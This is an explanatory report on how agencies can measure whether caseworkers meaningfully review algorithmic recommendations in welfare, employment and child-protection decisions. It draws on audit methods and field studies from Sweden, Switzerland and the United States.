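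The log also doesn't record changes that caseworkers make through their choice of answers, as in Halina's interview. Claimants can also give the answers that lead to the profile they want, which leaves the caseworker with nothing to override. *Profiling the unemployed* reports that unemployed people in Poland tried to game the system. Neither practice necessarily corrects an error, because the desired profile may not be the right one.

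A single rate also combines overrides that help claimants with overrides that harm them. Suppose software recommends 800 grants and 200 refusals. Caseworkers change 58 of the grants to refusals, but only 2 of the refusals to grants. The overall override rate is 6 per cent, but only 1 per cent of the people recommended for refusal benefit from an override. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a comparable imbalance in recruitment. A hiring manager may consider a successful candidate's score, profile and responses but reject another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. Review would then be meaningful for successful candidates but only nominal for rejected ones.

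Judging whether an override helps or harms a claimant requires knowing what that person needs, since a move to the third profile in Poland's system could help one person and harm another. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend recording when, why and for whom staff adjust decisions, so that agencies can spot unequal treatment in these adjustments and improve the system.

Managers can also make the rate less informative by trying to control it. According to EDPS, local managers in some Polish job centres discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. If managers instead required every caseworker to override 5 per cent of recommendations, Tomas would already meet the target, but a conscientious colleague with an accurate tool would have to override correct recommendations.

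Targets for speed or volume affect the override rate indirectly. EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, the Australian scheme that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent them debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper check, partly because performance targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy. A low override rate in such an office would reflect the targets more than the accuracy of the debts.

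### Tests that measure review

To estimate *s* and *f*, an agency needs to know which recommendations were wrong without relying on the caseworker's decision. It can reassess some cases or insert known errors into the recommendations.

The EDPS describes a parallel form of the "four-eyes principle", in which two people assess the same case without knowing each other's conclusions. In an audit of benefit decisions, the second caseworker should not see the software's recommendation either, because it could lead both people to make the same mistake. The second caseworker also needs to be able to gather missing evidence.

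An audit must include confirmed recommendations as well as overrides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends checking a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Suppose an agency has 10,000 decisions, including 590 overrides, and chooses 200 overrides and 400 confirmations at random for a blind second assessment. The assessors find that 170 of the overrides were corrective and that 21 of the confirmed recommendations were wrong. The agency can then work out the rest:

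1. If 85 per cent of all overrides were corrective, caseworkers overrode about 501 wrong recommendations.
2. If 5.25 per cent of the 9,410 confirmed recommendations were wrong, caseworkers missed about 494.
3. The software therefore made about 995 wrong recommendations, and caseworkers overrode roughly half of them.

The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 21 missed errors. Allowing only for chance variation in the sample of confirmations, *s* could plausibly lie anywhere between 40 and 61 per cent. This range is still far more informative than the override rate, which is consistent with any *s* from zero to 59 per cent when a tenth of recommendations are wrong.

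The main disadvantage is the time required. At 45 minutes each, 600 second assessments would take 450 hours, or about three months of one person's work. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which concerns general-purpose AI in policing, argues that meaningful verification can mean repeating the work the system was supposed to save. Checking only a sample takes less time but protects only the people in it. EDPS points out that sampling usually finds errors after the decision has already taken effect, and that people outside the sample may never learn of errors in their own cases. It recommends drawing samples that represent different groups and checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain.

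Checking a sample of decisions can show whether caseworkers review properly, but it does not replace their review of each decision. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, a law firm's summary of the ICO's draft guidance from March 2026, explains that a human must be involved in every decision about a person and that occasional spot checks are not enough.

An agency could also ask caseworkers to record their own judgement before they see the recommendation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about reviewing software, proposes tracking how many decisions have such a record and how often it differs from the machine's verdict. In a benefits office, auditors could use these records to see how often caseworkers abandoned their own judgement for the software's recommendation. They would still need a second assessment to tell whether the change improved the decision.

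Written reasons help when they contain something an auditor can check, such as "son moved out in March, rental contract seen". The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's guidance on auditing AI, tells organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them, and to set an acceptable error rate in advance. If the log gives reasons only for overrides, an auditor cannot tell from it why caseworkers confirmed the other recommendations.

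Review times are easy to collect and can expose nominal oversight. If a proper check requires reading three documents and the caseworker closes the file after eight seconds, the caseworker has not checked it properly. A long review time is much weaker evidence that a check took place, because the caseworker may have left the file open over lunch. Averages can also hide very short reviews. If nine files are closed in ten seconds each and one stays open for two hours, the average is about twelve minutes.

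Other useful measures cover what happens after a caseworker notices a problem. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends looking at how often reviewers escalate cases, whether they report near misses and whether they could change outcomes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), which is about AI agents, adds recovery. For a claimant, recovery would mean that the money arrived and the corrected record stayed corrected. An override rate does not measure this, because it includes overrides that never take effect in the payment system and so do not help the claimant.

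### Planting errors

A planted error is a wrong recommendation that auditors insert to see whether the caseworker catches it. Airports already use this method. Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model, shows security staff realistic but fake threats at unpredictable moments while they screen luggage by X-ray. The software immediately tells them whether they caught the item, so the test also trains them.

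The ICO lists a related option, "mystery shopping", in which an organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to check that the human's input is meaningful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking the share of planted faults that reviewers catch and comparing the reviewers' override rate with the machine's measured error rate.

The catch rate for planted errors measures only *s*. A caseworker who overrides everything would catch them all, so auditors also need to include recommendations they know are right. The result also depends on which kinds of errors they plant. Staff may easily spot a claimant whose recorded age is 140 and still miss an outdated address. A caseworker who catches 10 of 20 planted errors might have a true catch rate between about 30 and 70 per cent. That range is too wide for ranking individuals, but combining the results of many colleagues could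 narrow it enough to assess an office.

Sometimes a software fault provides the test by accident. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examines a child protection screening tool that showed staff some miscalculated scores. The researchers later compared these with the correctly calculated scores and found that call workers were more likely to override when the displayed score was significantly wrong. The comparison required no deception, but real families had faced the consequences of the fault.

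A planted error in a real claim could do the same kind of harm. If auditors change a grant to a refusal and the caseworker confirms it, someone has to intercept the decision before the claimant loses money. Even if that works, the claimant may have waited longer or spent a day finding documents nobody needed. A false fraud flag would be worse, since it could stop a payment or prompt an interview about an offence the agency knows did not happen.

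Auditors can avoid most of this harm by using fictional claimants or closed cases whose correct outcome they have already verified. But caseworkers cannot phone a fictional claimant unless a tester answers. If they can consult only the file, the test measures how well they read it but not how well they investigate. Closed cases have a similar limitation, and staff might recognise them.

Fictional cases also take time from real claimants. If 100 caseworkers each spend twelve minutes a day on one fictional case, they use 20 hours of working time a day, the equivalent of two and a half full-time caseworkers. An agency with a long queue would have to hire staff or accept longer waits. It could reduce the lost time by testing for only two weeks a year, although caseworkers might be unusually careful during those weeks.

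The agency also owes it to staff to tell them that test cases exist, though it need not reveal which ones they are. If managers use the results to punish individuals, caseworkers may start overriding anything that looks slightly odd, and honest claimants would have to answer more questions. EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when errors are rare, so regular planted errors may improve review, but they would also make it harder to measure how carefully staff work when they aren't being tested.

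### When the right answer is unclear

All these tests assume that someone can say whether a recommendation was wrong. Even in Nadia's case, which seems easy, the agency has to choose a definition of "wrong". An auditor who checks only the calculation would count the recommendation as right and the caseworker's phone call and override as a mistake.

Wrong predictions are more difficult to identify in profiling. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decisions, says that predictions about people always have a margin of error and that what is true of a large group may not be true of an individual. As with a fraud score, a single outcome cannot show that the prediction was wrong. If a jobseeker whom the model expected to stay out of work finds a job after two months, the support she received may have changed the outcome.

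Where the law leaves discretion, two caseworkers can reach different decisions and both be right. One might give a scarce training place to a single father with an irregular work history, while the other might give it to an older woman who has been out of work longer. An auditor who treats personal preference as the correct answer would count differences of opinion as errors. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine learning systems, notes that human reviewers may interpret correctness differently. The EDPS says that people who oversee tasks without an objective right answer need guidance on how to judge whether a decision is good.

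One solution is to count a recommendation as wrong only when it falls outside the range of decisions that the law and the facts allow. To estimate that range, an agency could give the same files to three experienced caseworkers, working separately and without seeing the recommendation. They would record every outcome they considered acceptable, not just the one they preferred. The agency would report disputed cases separately instead of counting those recommendations as right or wrong.

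Suppose the panel examines 1,000 randomly chosen cases. All three members find the recommended outcome unacceptable in 60 cases, and they disagree in another 90. The error rate is then 6 per cent if the agency counts only the 60 cases as errors, and 15 per cent if it also counts the 90 disputed ones. If the original caseworkers overrode 3 per cent of recommendations, they caught at most half of the errors by the first count and at most a fifth by the second.

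## Whether overriding the output improves decisions

Blind second assessments and planted errors work only if an agency sets them up in advance. Several researchers have instead used records of ordinary decisions to test whether overrides improve results. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) examines 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers at the Swedish employment service made about jobseekers who became unemployed in 2022. It estimates what would have happened if the caseworkers had followed every recommendation.

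### Sweden's profiling tool

Caseworkers at the service's central offices mainly chose between leaving each jobseeker to search for work alone, with online tools, and assigning them to a programme. Programmes ranged from job search assistance, in which private firms coached people and helped with applications, to intensive support such as vocational training or language courses. The government wanted places on these programmes to go to people at high risk of long-term unemployment.

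The software scored a jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months using 26 pieces of information, including age, education, earlier periods of unemployment and the unemployment rate in the person's postcode area. It then compared the score with a cutoff that depended on how long the person had been unemployed. Caseworkers saw the recommended category but not the score. They spoke to the jobseeker in a remote meeting, asked standard questions and made the decision. They could also correct the data and run the tool again.

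The tool's classifications left plenty of room for improvement. The employment service put their accuracy at 68 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for random classification. The tool had little information about individuals, so it relied heavily on postcodes and distinguished poorly between neighbours.

Caseworkers overrode 13.5 per cent of the recommendations, a far higher rate than in Poland. The table shows how they responded to each kind of recommendation, using a slightly larger sample than the main analysis.

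| Recommendation | Left to search alone | Job search assistance | Intensive support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 107,865 | 0 | 10,953 |
| Job search assistance | 2,798 | 2,262 | 2,008 |
| Intensive support | 4,034 | 0 | 1,443 |

Caseworkers overrode about 9 per cent of recommendations to search alone but 54 per cent of recommendations for a programme. (Rambjer does not count a move from one kind of programme to the other as an override.) The second figure may be too high, because the service kept no direct record of the final decision. If someone with a recommendation for intensive support had not started a programme within three months, Rambjer assumed that the caseworker had left them to search alone. In some of these cases, the caseworker may have accepted the recommendation and the programme may have started late.

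The two zeros reflect a rule that caseworkers needed a committee's approval to move someone into job search assistance against the recommendation. A caseworker who thought a person needed some coaching could choose no programme or intensive support without approval, but not this middle option. The results therefore describe overrides by caseworkers who had wide but incomplete freedom to depart from the recommendation. The service lifted the restriction in April 2023.

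Within those limits, caseworkers decided independently of the recommendation. People just above and just below the cutoff had almost the same score but opposite recommendations. If the recommendation had influenced caseworkers, the share of people they left to search alone would have jumped at the cutoff. Rambjer found no jump, because caseworkers overrode about 70 per cent of the recommendations just below it.

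### The missing-outcome problem

To judge these overrides, Rambjer needed to know who would have found work without a programme, which nobody can observe for people who took part in one. Economists call this the selective labels problem, because the decision under study also determines which outcomes researchers can see. Leaving out these participants would distort the comparison. For instance, caseworkers may have chosen them because they seemed discouraged, in which case they were probably less likely to find work on their own than their scores suggested.

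The booking system offered a way around the problem because jobseekers picked a meeting time without knowing which caseworker they would get, and the service distributed the meetings among caseworkers in no systematic way. Each caseworker therefore saw something close to a random sample of jobseekers. Rambjer checked this by testing whether characteristics such as age, sex and education predicted how often a jobseeker's caseworker overrode recommendations, and found almost no relationship.

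Caseworkers with similar jobseekers still made different choices. Some left 71 per cent of people to search alone and others as many as 97 per cent. Rambjer used these differences to estimate the missing outcomes, with a method that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed to study American bail judges:

1. Take all the jobseekers with scores above a certain cutoff. Strict adherence to the algorithm at that cutoff would leave all of them to search alone.
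2. For each caseworker, work out what share of this group they left to search alone, and how many of those people found full-time work within six months.
3. Draw a line through the caseworkers' results and extend it to the point where a caseworker would leave everyone to search alone. The value at that point is the estimated employment rate under the algorithm.
4. Repeat this for other cutoffs, then compare each caseworker with the algorithm at the cutoff that leaves the same share of people to search alone.

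Suppose that in one such group, caseworkers who left 80 per cent of people to search alone saw 62 per cent of them find work, while those who left 90 per cent alone saw 60 per cent find work. The rate falls by two points for every ten-point rise in the share left alone. No caseworker left the whole group alone, but extending the trend to that case gives 58 per cent, which is the estimate for the algorithm.

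The method requires no assumption about how well the programmes work, but it depends on extending the line correctly. Rambjer also tried a more cautious approach, which assumed first that none of the people with missing outcomes would have found work on their own and then that all of them would have. The resulting range was too wide to show whether caseworkers or the algorithm did better.

### What the Swedish overrides achieved

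Among people whom caseworkers left to search for work alone, employment was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people. One in five caseworkers did better than the algorithm.

| Who chose the people to search alone | Employment rate compared with a random choice |
|---|---|
| The algorithm without the cutoffs for time unemployed | 2.8 points higher |
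| The algorithm as the service used it | 1.8 points higher |
| Caseworkers | 0.5 points higher |

The caseworkers did slightly better than chance but lost most of the algorithm's advantage. The service had already lost about one point through its cutoffs, which favoured people who had been unemployed for longer over people at high risk who had only just registered. The cutoffs did nearly as much damage as the overrides, and caseworkers could not have noticed this because they never saw the scores.

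The simple averages obscure the effect of the overrides. If caseworkers had strictly followed the algorithm's recommendations, 91 per cent of jobseekers would have searched alone, and 56.6 per cent of those would have found work. In practice, caseworkers left 87.4 per cent to search alone, and 56.5 per cent of those found work. The two employment rates are almost equal, but the caseworkers' rate should have been higher, because they sent more people to programmes and could have chosen those with the poorest prospects.

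This test measures whether programme places went to the people least likely to find work alone, not whether the places did any good. Suppose two jobseekers are competing for one place. The programme would raise Anders's chance of finding work from 20 to 25 per cent, and Birgit's from 50 to 70 per cent. The algorithm would choose Anders, because he is less likely to find work alone. A caseworker who chose Birgit instead would raise the expected number of people in work from 0.75 to 0.9, but that decision would count as a bad override under this test.

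Rambjer therefore also compared total employment between jobseekers whose caseworkers often overrode the output and those whose caseworkers rarely did. If caseworkers were choosing people like Birgit, more overrides should have led to more employment. Instead, overriding at the average rate reduced full-time employment within six months by 1.4 percentage points compared with never overriding. After 12 months, the estimated effect on employment was smaller and no longer statistically significant, but earnings over the year were still about 3 per cent lower.

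People on a training course have less time to look for work, which can lower employment for a while even if the course is useful. Rambjer attributes only a small part of the result to this effect and most of it to which people the caseworkers chose, rather than how many. But the data end too early to show whether some of the training helped in later years.

The caseworkers who did better than the algorithm were no more experienced than their colleagues and earned about the same. They overrode it slightly less often, in 12.2 per cent of cases compared with 13.9 per cent for their colleagues.

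### When a correct override looks like a mistake

Caseworkers had to give a reason when they overrode a recommendation for job search assistance. The table shows how many people found full-time work within six months when a caseworker overrode the recommendation and left them to search alone. Rambjer estimates that about 56 per cent of all jobseekers would have found such work without a programme.

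| Caseworker's reason | Cases | Found work |
|---|---|---|
| Already had some work or would soon start a job | 1,164 | 79% |
| Had a good chance of finding work | 502 | 62% |
| Was getting help from a body funded by employers and unions | 295 | 39% |
| Sat on the board of a company | 448 | 38% |
| Declined the programme | 195 | 24% |

The second row suggests that caseworkers could sometimes recognise people who would manage alone. The comparison is imperfect, because people with this recommendation had usually been unemployed for longer than most. Still, if caseworkers had simply been poor at predicting, these people should have done worse than average. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers probably had other aims, such as giving places to the people they thought would benefit most, and that they misjudged who those people were.

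The caseworkers may have decided correctly even where the figures further down the table are low. Under the service's criteria, someone who sits on a company's board does not qualify for a programme. A caseworker who noticed that a person sat on a board and overrode the recommendation was applying the criteria, even though most of these people were still out of work six months later. An official checking eligibility would therefore count the override as correct, although an employment study counts it as a bad choice.

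Caseworkers were supposed to consider jobseekers' wishes, but they could insist on a programme and refer anyone who refused for a possible sanction. Letting people decline a programme may have reduced employment, but it also had two effects that employment figures don't measure. It respected their choice and spared them a possible loss of benefits.

Neither an average nor a claimant's own outcome can show whether a caseworker treated that claimant fairly. A caseworker might refuse to look at a claimant's medical letter and send her on an unsuitable course, and the claimant might still find a job.

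### Immigrants, natives and the cost of a smaller gap

The algorithm recommended a programme for 16.1 per cent of immigrants and 6.6 per cent of natives. Rambjer calculates that the difference in job prospects between the two groups justified only part of this gap. After the caseworkers' overrides, 15.3 per cent of immigrants and 12.7 per cent of natives were in the programme group, narrowing the gap from 9.5 percentage points to 2.6.

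The caseworkers reduced the disparity in access almost entirely by giving natives more places. More overriding was associated with lower employment among natives within six months, while Rambjer found no clear effect on immigrants. The overrides thus did not help either group into work, at least in the short term.

Caseworkers also created a new disparity. The algorithm had recommended programmes slightly more often for women than for men, but caseworkers assigned 14.3 per cent of men and 12.3 per cent of women to one. Rambjer treats a place as an advantage, so he describes the original gap as a bias against natives and the new one as a bias against women. But a place may be a burden for a jobseeker who doesn't want the course and could lose money by refusing it.

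### An experiment with Swiss caseworkers

All the Swedish caseworkers received recommendations, so the study cannot compare their decisions with and without the software. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg that makes such a comparison. The experiment covered 3,183 people who registered as unemployed between October 2013 and February 2014, and their 86 caseworkers.

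After the first meeting, the caseworker recorded details such as the jobseeker's motivation and the quality of their applications, and estimated how long the person would take to find work. The software combined these details with official records to make its own prediction. It showed caseworkers this prediction for a random half of the jobseekers. Each caseworker therefore saw the prediction for some jobseekers and not others, so differences between caseworkers cannot explain the results.

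The canton wanted caseworkers to spot people at risk of long-term unemployment and help them early, but the software was much less accurate than its designers had expected. Its predictions explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3 per cent for the caseworkers' own estimates, so a caseworker who ignored the software would usually have lost little.

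About three months later, Arni and Körtner compared the caseworkers' new estimates with their original ones. They had both estimates for only 37 per cent of the jobseekers. Caseworkers in both halves of the experiment had revised their views, because they had since learned more about each person. Seeing a prediction led to only modest further changes, mainly when the predicted period of unemployment was short.

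The effect on caseworkers' decisions was clearer, and it was the opposite of what the canton wanted. When the software predicted that someone would find work within 90 days, the caseworker was about 6 percentage points more likely to hold a second meeting within a month. People predicted to stay unemployed for a long time saw no such increase. The predictions had little effect on programme places, sanctions or the number of job applications that caseworkers required.

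The extra attention seems to have worked. Among people predicted to find work quickly, the share who found it within three months was almost 7 percentage points higher when the caseworker had seen the prediction, and their later earnings were no lower. The software therefore helped some people find work sooner, but they were the people who needed help least.

This resembles the creaming in Polish job centres, where staff favoured people who were easy to place. But in the half of the experiment without predictions, caseworkers did not hold more early meetings with people they themselves expected to find work quickly. Arni and Körtner suggest instead that caseworkers want to avoid blame. If someone predicted to find work quickly stays unemployed for a long time, a supervisor may conclude that the caseworker did too little.

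Their model can be put in terms of days. Suppose a caseworker expects a person to take *D* days to find work without extra help, and can shorten this by a share *e* through extra effort. The software predicts *p* days, and the supervisor accepts any result up to *κp* days, where *κ* is a measure of the supervisor's tolerance. To stay within the limit, the caseworker needs

*D*(1 − *e*) ≤ *κp*, or *e* ≥ 1 − *κp*/*D*

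If *D* is 100 and *κ* is 1, a prediction of 120 days requires no extra effort. A prediction of 80 days requires the caseworker to shorten the search by 20 per cent, and a prediction of 60 days by 40 per cent. With a prediction of 10 days, the caseworker would probably consider the target hopeless and not try. Under the model, caseworkers therefore make the most effort when the prediction is short and they expect a fairly short search themselves. The increase in meetings was largest in these cases.

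The explanation fits the data, but the researchers did not observe supervisors comparing results with predictions or blaming anyone. The explanation is based partly on practice in Swiss offices, where supervisors monitor how quickly people find jobs and discuss the figures with caseworkers.

The software in the experiment predicted a number of days and recommended no action, so the experiment doesn't measure overrides. Caseworkers were completely free to decide what to do, and an override log would have been empty. The software still changed who received help, so an agency that monitored only overrides would have missed the software's main effect.

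### How child protection staff respond to wrong scores

Child protection agencies provide the closest field evidence on whether staff notice a faulty output. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's official records. The software also labelled some high-risk reports "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close these without an investigation.

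*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examines this tool's miscalculated scores. A fault made some database queries return zero instead of the correct figure. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. They had evidently noticed signs of risk that the displayed score did not reflect.

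Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports with the mandatory label and 57 per cent of those that had the label by mistake. The difference suggests that they recognised some of the mistakes and were willing to ask a supervisor for approval. Some of the investigations of wrongly labelled reports may have been justified, because the caller could have described a danger that did not appear in the records.

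In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from the score the software should have produced. Even a correctly calculated score can be a poor guide to a child's safety. Among the investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This supports the call workers' judgement, but only for families they chose to investigate. Nobody knows how many of the remaining families needed help, which is another form of the missing-outcome problem.

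According to the researchers, it probably helped that workers could open the original records, which still contained the correct information, and that they had learned the job before the software arrived. Staff who have always worked with a score might be less used to searching the records themselves.

### Discussions that rarely changed

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports for about 12 minutes each. The county randomly chose which teams could see a risk score, and those teams looked at it only after forming an initial view.

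The score changed the decision in two cases. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse, but a score of 16 prompted them to reconsider the child's unexplained cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already looking into the child's situation. The number is small partly because many of the 207 reports went to teams without access to scores.

Caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their view and found mid-range scores useless. When a score surprised them, they usually looked for a fault in the software instead of reconsidering the case. Some of their objections were correct, since the score did not account for the contents of the current report. Others came from misunderstandings, as when several caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, although the software did not use criminal records.

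The teams were not deferring to the software, but this does not show that they decided well, because people who can explain away every surprising score will also dismiss the correct ones. Eiermann and colleagues did not follow the children afterwards, so they do not know how often the teams were right to keep their first decision.

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) measured the effect of a similar tool on a much larger scale, using about 130,000 records from a county in the western United States from October 2020 to September 2023. Because of a technical limitation, only teams that met in the morning could see the scores. The researchers compared morning and afternoon decisions before and after the county introduced the tool in December 2021.

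The researchers report that access to the scores slightly reduced investigations of low-risk reports and moved some families to a less formal kind of assessment. They found no such effect for high-risk reports, and the changes faded after the first months. They think established routines and staff discretion limited the tool's influence.

These results are less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. The morning and afternoon teams handled somewhat different reports, and the researchers lacked exact meeting times from before the tool was introduced. The draft also contradicts itself, since its summary describes a fall in investigations of low-risk reports while one passage attributes the overall effect to a rise. Vaithianathan draws attention to the limits of such tools, but the research centre where she works helped develop the one in Douglas County.

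Other trials have produced different results. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills in which a similar tool improved the accuracy of interventions and reduced child injuries recorded by hospitals. Eiermann and colleagues write that in a Douglas County trial, staff with access to scores investigated slightly more high-risk reports but no fewer low-risk ones, which is the reverse of the pattern in the western county.

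### Why the findings differ

The studies put people in different positions and measured different things.

| Study | What staff saw | Freedom to depart | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambjer | A recommended category | Wide, but a committee controlled moves into job search assistance | Employment, compared with following every recommendation |
| Arni and Körtner | A predicted number of days | Complete | Help and employment, compared with having no prediction |
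| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* | A score that was sometimes miscalculated | A supervisor had to approve some overrides | Decisions on wrong scores, compared with correct ones |
| Eiermann and colleagues | A score, after a first discussion | Complete | Whether the score changed the discussion or decision |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | A score, in morning meetings | Complete | Decisions, compared with meetings that had no score |

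The Swedish and Allegheny results could both be true of the same office, even though they appear to conflict. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them based on corrupted data. Caseworkers override 30 of those 50 and improve the decision each time. They also override 105 of the other 950, improving 30 decisions and making 75 worse. A researcher who studied only the 50 recommendations based on corrupted data would find that caseworkers corrected 60 per cent of the errors. A researcher who compared all 135 overrides with the software's recommendations would find that overriding left the office with 15 fewer good decisions.

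The type of error also matters, because people are likely to do better at correcting a fact than at improving a forecast. An Allegheny worker could open a family's file and find the history that the software had missed. A Swedish caseworker had to predict whether a person would find work and whether a course would help, which could not be looked up in a file.

The conclusion can also depend on what is compared. Rambjer compares caseworkers with the algorithm acting alone, while the Swiss study and the study of morning meetings compare staff who have a prediction with staff who don't. Caseworkers could make better decisions with a tool than without it, even if their overrides made the results worse than the algorithm's alone. The Swedish data cannot show whether this happened, because no group of caseworkers worked without the tool.

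### What carries over to benefit decisions

The Allegheny findings apply most directly to cases like Nadia's, where the software uses an outdated record and the caseworker can obtain the correct one. They give less reason to expect overrides to help when the scoring rules themselves are bad, as in Poland.

Child protection staff also had more time than many benefits caseworkers. In the western county, a team of up to four people discussed up to four reports an hour, so a full team spent about an hour of combined working time on each. A Polish caseworker had around five minutes for an interview. The American staff also had colleagues to consult and records to read, so an agency should not expect the same results from one person with a long queue.

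The mistakes that staff fear also differ. A child protection worker who closes a report may leave a child in danger, which could explain why high scores had more influence than low ones in Douglas County. Benefits staff who fear paying the wrong person might similarly take a fraud warning seriously but give little weight to a score suggesting that a claimant is honest. None of these studies tests this in a benefits office.

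The Swedish study is the closest to benefits work, but it concerns who gets employment support, not who is entitled to money. Its results give reason to doubt that caseworkers can improve on predictions by relying on their impressions of people, but they don't count against overriding a refusal when a rental contract proves that the address on file is wrong.

Sweden introduced a new version of the tool in April 2023. It is more accurate, at 74.9 per cent according to the service, and lists the factors that mattered most for each prediction. Caseworkers can also now override any recommendation without asking a committee. A study of the newer decisions could show whether overrides have improved, but because the service made all these changes at once, a simple comparison with 2022 would not show which of them helped.

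## Intervening before the recommendation is made

If a jobseeker's details were wrong or out of date, Swedish caseworkers could correct them and run the profiling tool again to get a new recommendation, instead of overriding the first one.

Besides correcting errors, caseworkers can influence a recommendation in advance when they translate people's situations into the fixed answers on a form. They sometimes choose an answer because it leads to the result they want. They can also form a provisional judgement before they see the recommendation, which changes nothing in the data but gives them something to compare the recommendation with. The table applies all four practices to Nadia, whose adult son has moved out although the register still lists him at her address.

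| Kind of intervention | What Nadia's caseworker might do | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a factual error | Remove the son from the household after seeing his rental contract | The contract |
| Translating a situation into a fixed answer | Enter 400 euros as her monthly income, although her cleaning hours vary | Her payslips, and any note on how the caseworker chose the figure |
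| Choosing an answer to obtain a wanted result | Leave the son at the address but enter his income as zero, to avoid waiting for the contract | His wage records, if the auditor thinks of looking at them |
| Forming a provisional judgement | Write "probably eligible, son has moved" before opening the recommendation | When the caseworker wrote the note, and whether the final decision agrees with it |

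Entering the son's income as zero would give Nadia the benefit she is entitled to, but it would make the record false. If the son later applied for support, that record could make him look eligible when he is not. An auditor who checked only whether the decision in Nadia's case was right would find nothing wrong.

Often only the caseworker's motive separates an honest translation from a manipulation, and the record may not show it, as in Poland.

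### Correcting the data and running the tool again

In Rambjer's Swedish data, 72 per cent of jobseekers received their first score when they registered online, usually before they had spoken to a caseworker. The tool relied partly on their own answers about education, experience and the job they wanted, which the employment service could not verify. Caseworkers first profiled jobseekers a median of ten days later. Caseworkers updated the score only if they learned something new at the meeting.

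Five per cent of these first-meeting profilings changed the recommendation. The changes in score ranged from −0.76 to 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1. For most people, the tool recommended a programme if the score was below 0.2. A correction that raised a score from 0.15 to 0.25 would therefore change the recommendation, while a much larger one, from 0.3 to 0.9, would not. Caseworkers saw only the recommended category, so they could not tell how much a correction had changed the score.

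The 5 per cent figure measures how often recommendations changed, not how often caseworkers corrected errors. Rambjer does not report whether the new data were more accurate than the old. Some changes may reflect events since registration, such as a jobseeker deciding to look for a different kind of work.

Caseworkers could correct only the information that the tool used. The standard questions for the meeting covered Swedish language skills and health problems, but none of the tool's 26 inputs covered language skills or health problems short of a disability. A caseworker who learned that someone spoke little Swedish could not add this to the data, and could act on it only by overriding the recommendation.

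Correcting one jobseeker's education level and running the tool again would also not repair the records it was trained on. When the employment service checked case files by hand, 20 to 25 per cent contained notes about a job or course of study that had never been entered in its register.

### Turning a life into fixed answers

Germany's ALLEGRO system shows how much judgement can go into the data for a simple calculation. Job centres began using it in 2014 to work out the basic unemployment benefit, then called ALG II. *Surveillance, Discretion and Governance in Automated Welfare*, by Well, Currie and Stewart, describes how a caseworker enters the claimant's circumstances, the software calculates the benefit, and the caseworker checks the result, sometimes with a colleague.

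Some entries are straightforward, such as the amount of a pension. Others require the caseworker's judgment. If claimants own their home, for example, the caseworker has to assess whether it is "appropriate" or so large or valuable that they must sell it and live on the proceeds first. The caseworker also has to decide whether people who share a home are responsible for supporting each other.

Suppose Karim shares a flat with Lena, who earns 2,500 euros a month. Her income does not count if the caseworker records them as flatmates, but it reduces his benefit, perhaps to nothing, if the caseworker records them as a couple. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so checking it cannot reveal whether the caseworker misjudged the relationship. To find out, a colleague would have to reread Karim's papers or speak to him.

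Well and colleagues see advantages in this arrangement. The rules are public, and claimants know what information the decision depends on and can dispute a result in person at the job centre. Because a human makes each assessment, discrimination can also be traced to the official responsible.

But the same discretion allows officials to treat people badly. The benefit recipients in the study said documents had gone missing and staff had pressed them not to apply for support they were entitled to. The burden of proof can also fall on the claimant, so Karim would have to show that he and Lena are not a couple. The researchers conducted only six interviews, in 2019, and the employment agency did not let them speak to its software developers. The study therefore offers hypotheses about ALLEGRO and does not measure how well caseworkers used their discretion.

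### Choosing answers to get a result

Caseworkers have a stronger reason to adjust their answers when they cannot change the result. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months studying a child welfare agency in the American Midwest, attending 55 meetings and interviewing 20 people. The law required the agency to use the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) assessment. Its designers intended it as a structured way to share information about a child, but the state also used the scores to set payments to foster parents.

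Payments were higher for children with greater recorded mental health needs. When foster parents objected that the amount was too low, caseworkers raised the scores. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees were frustrated that the tool left them so little discretion. Saxena and colleagues conclude that caseworkers could regain some control over the outcome only by manipulating the inputs.

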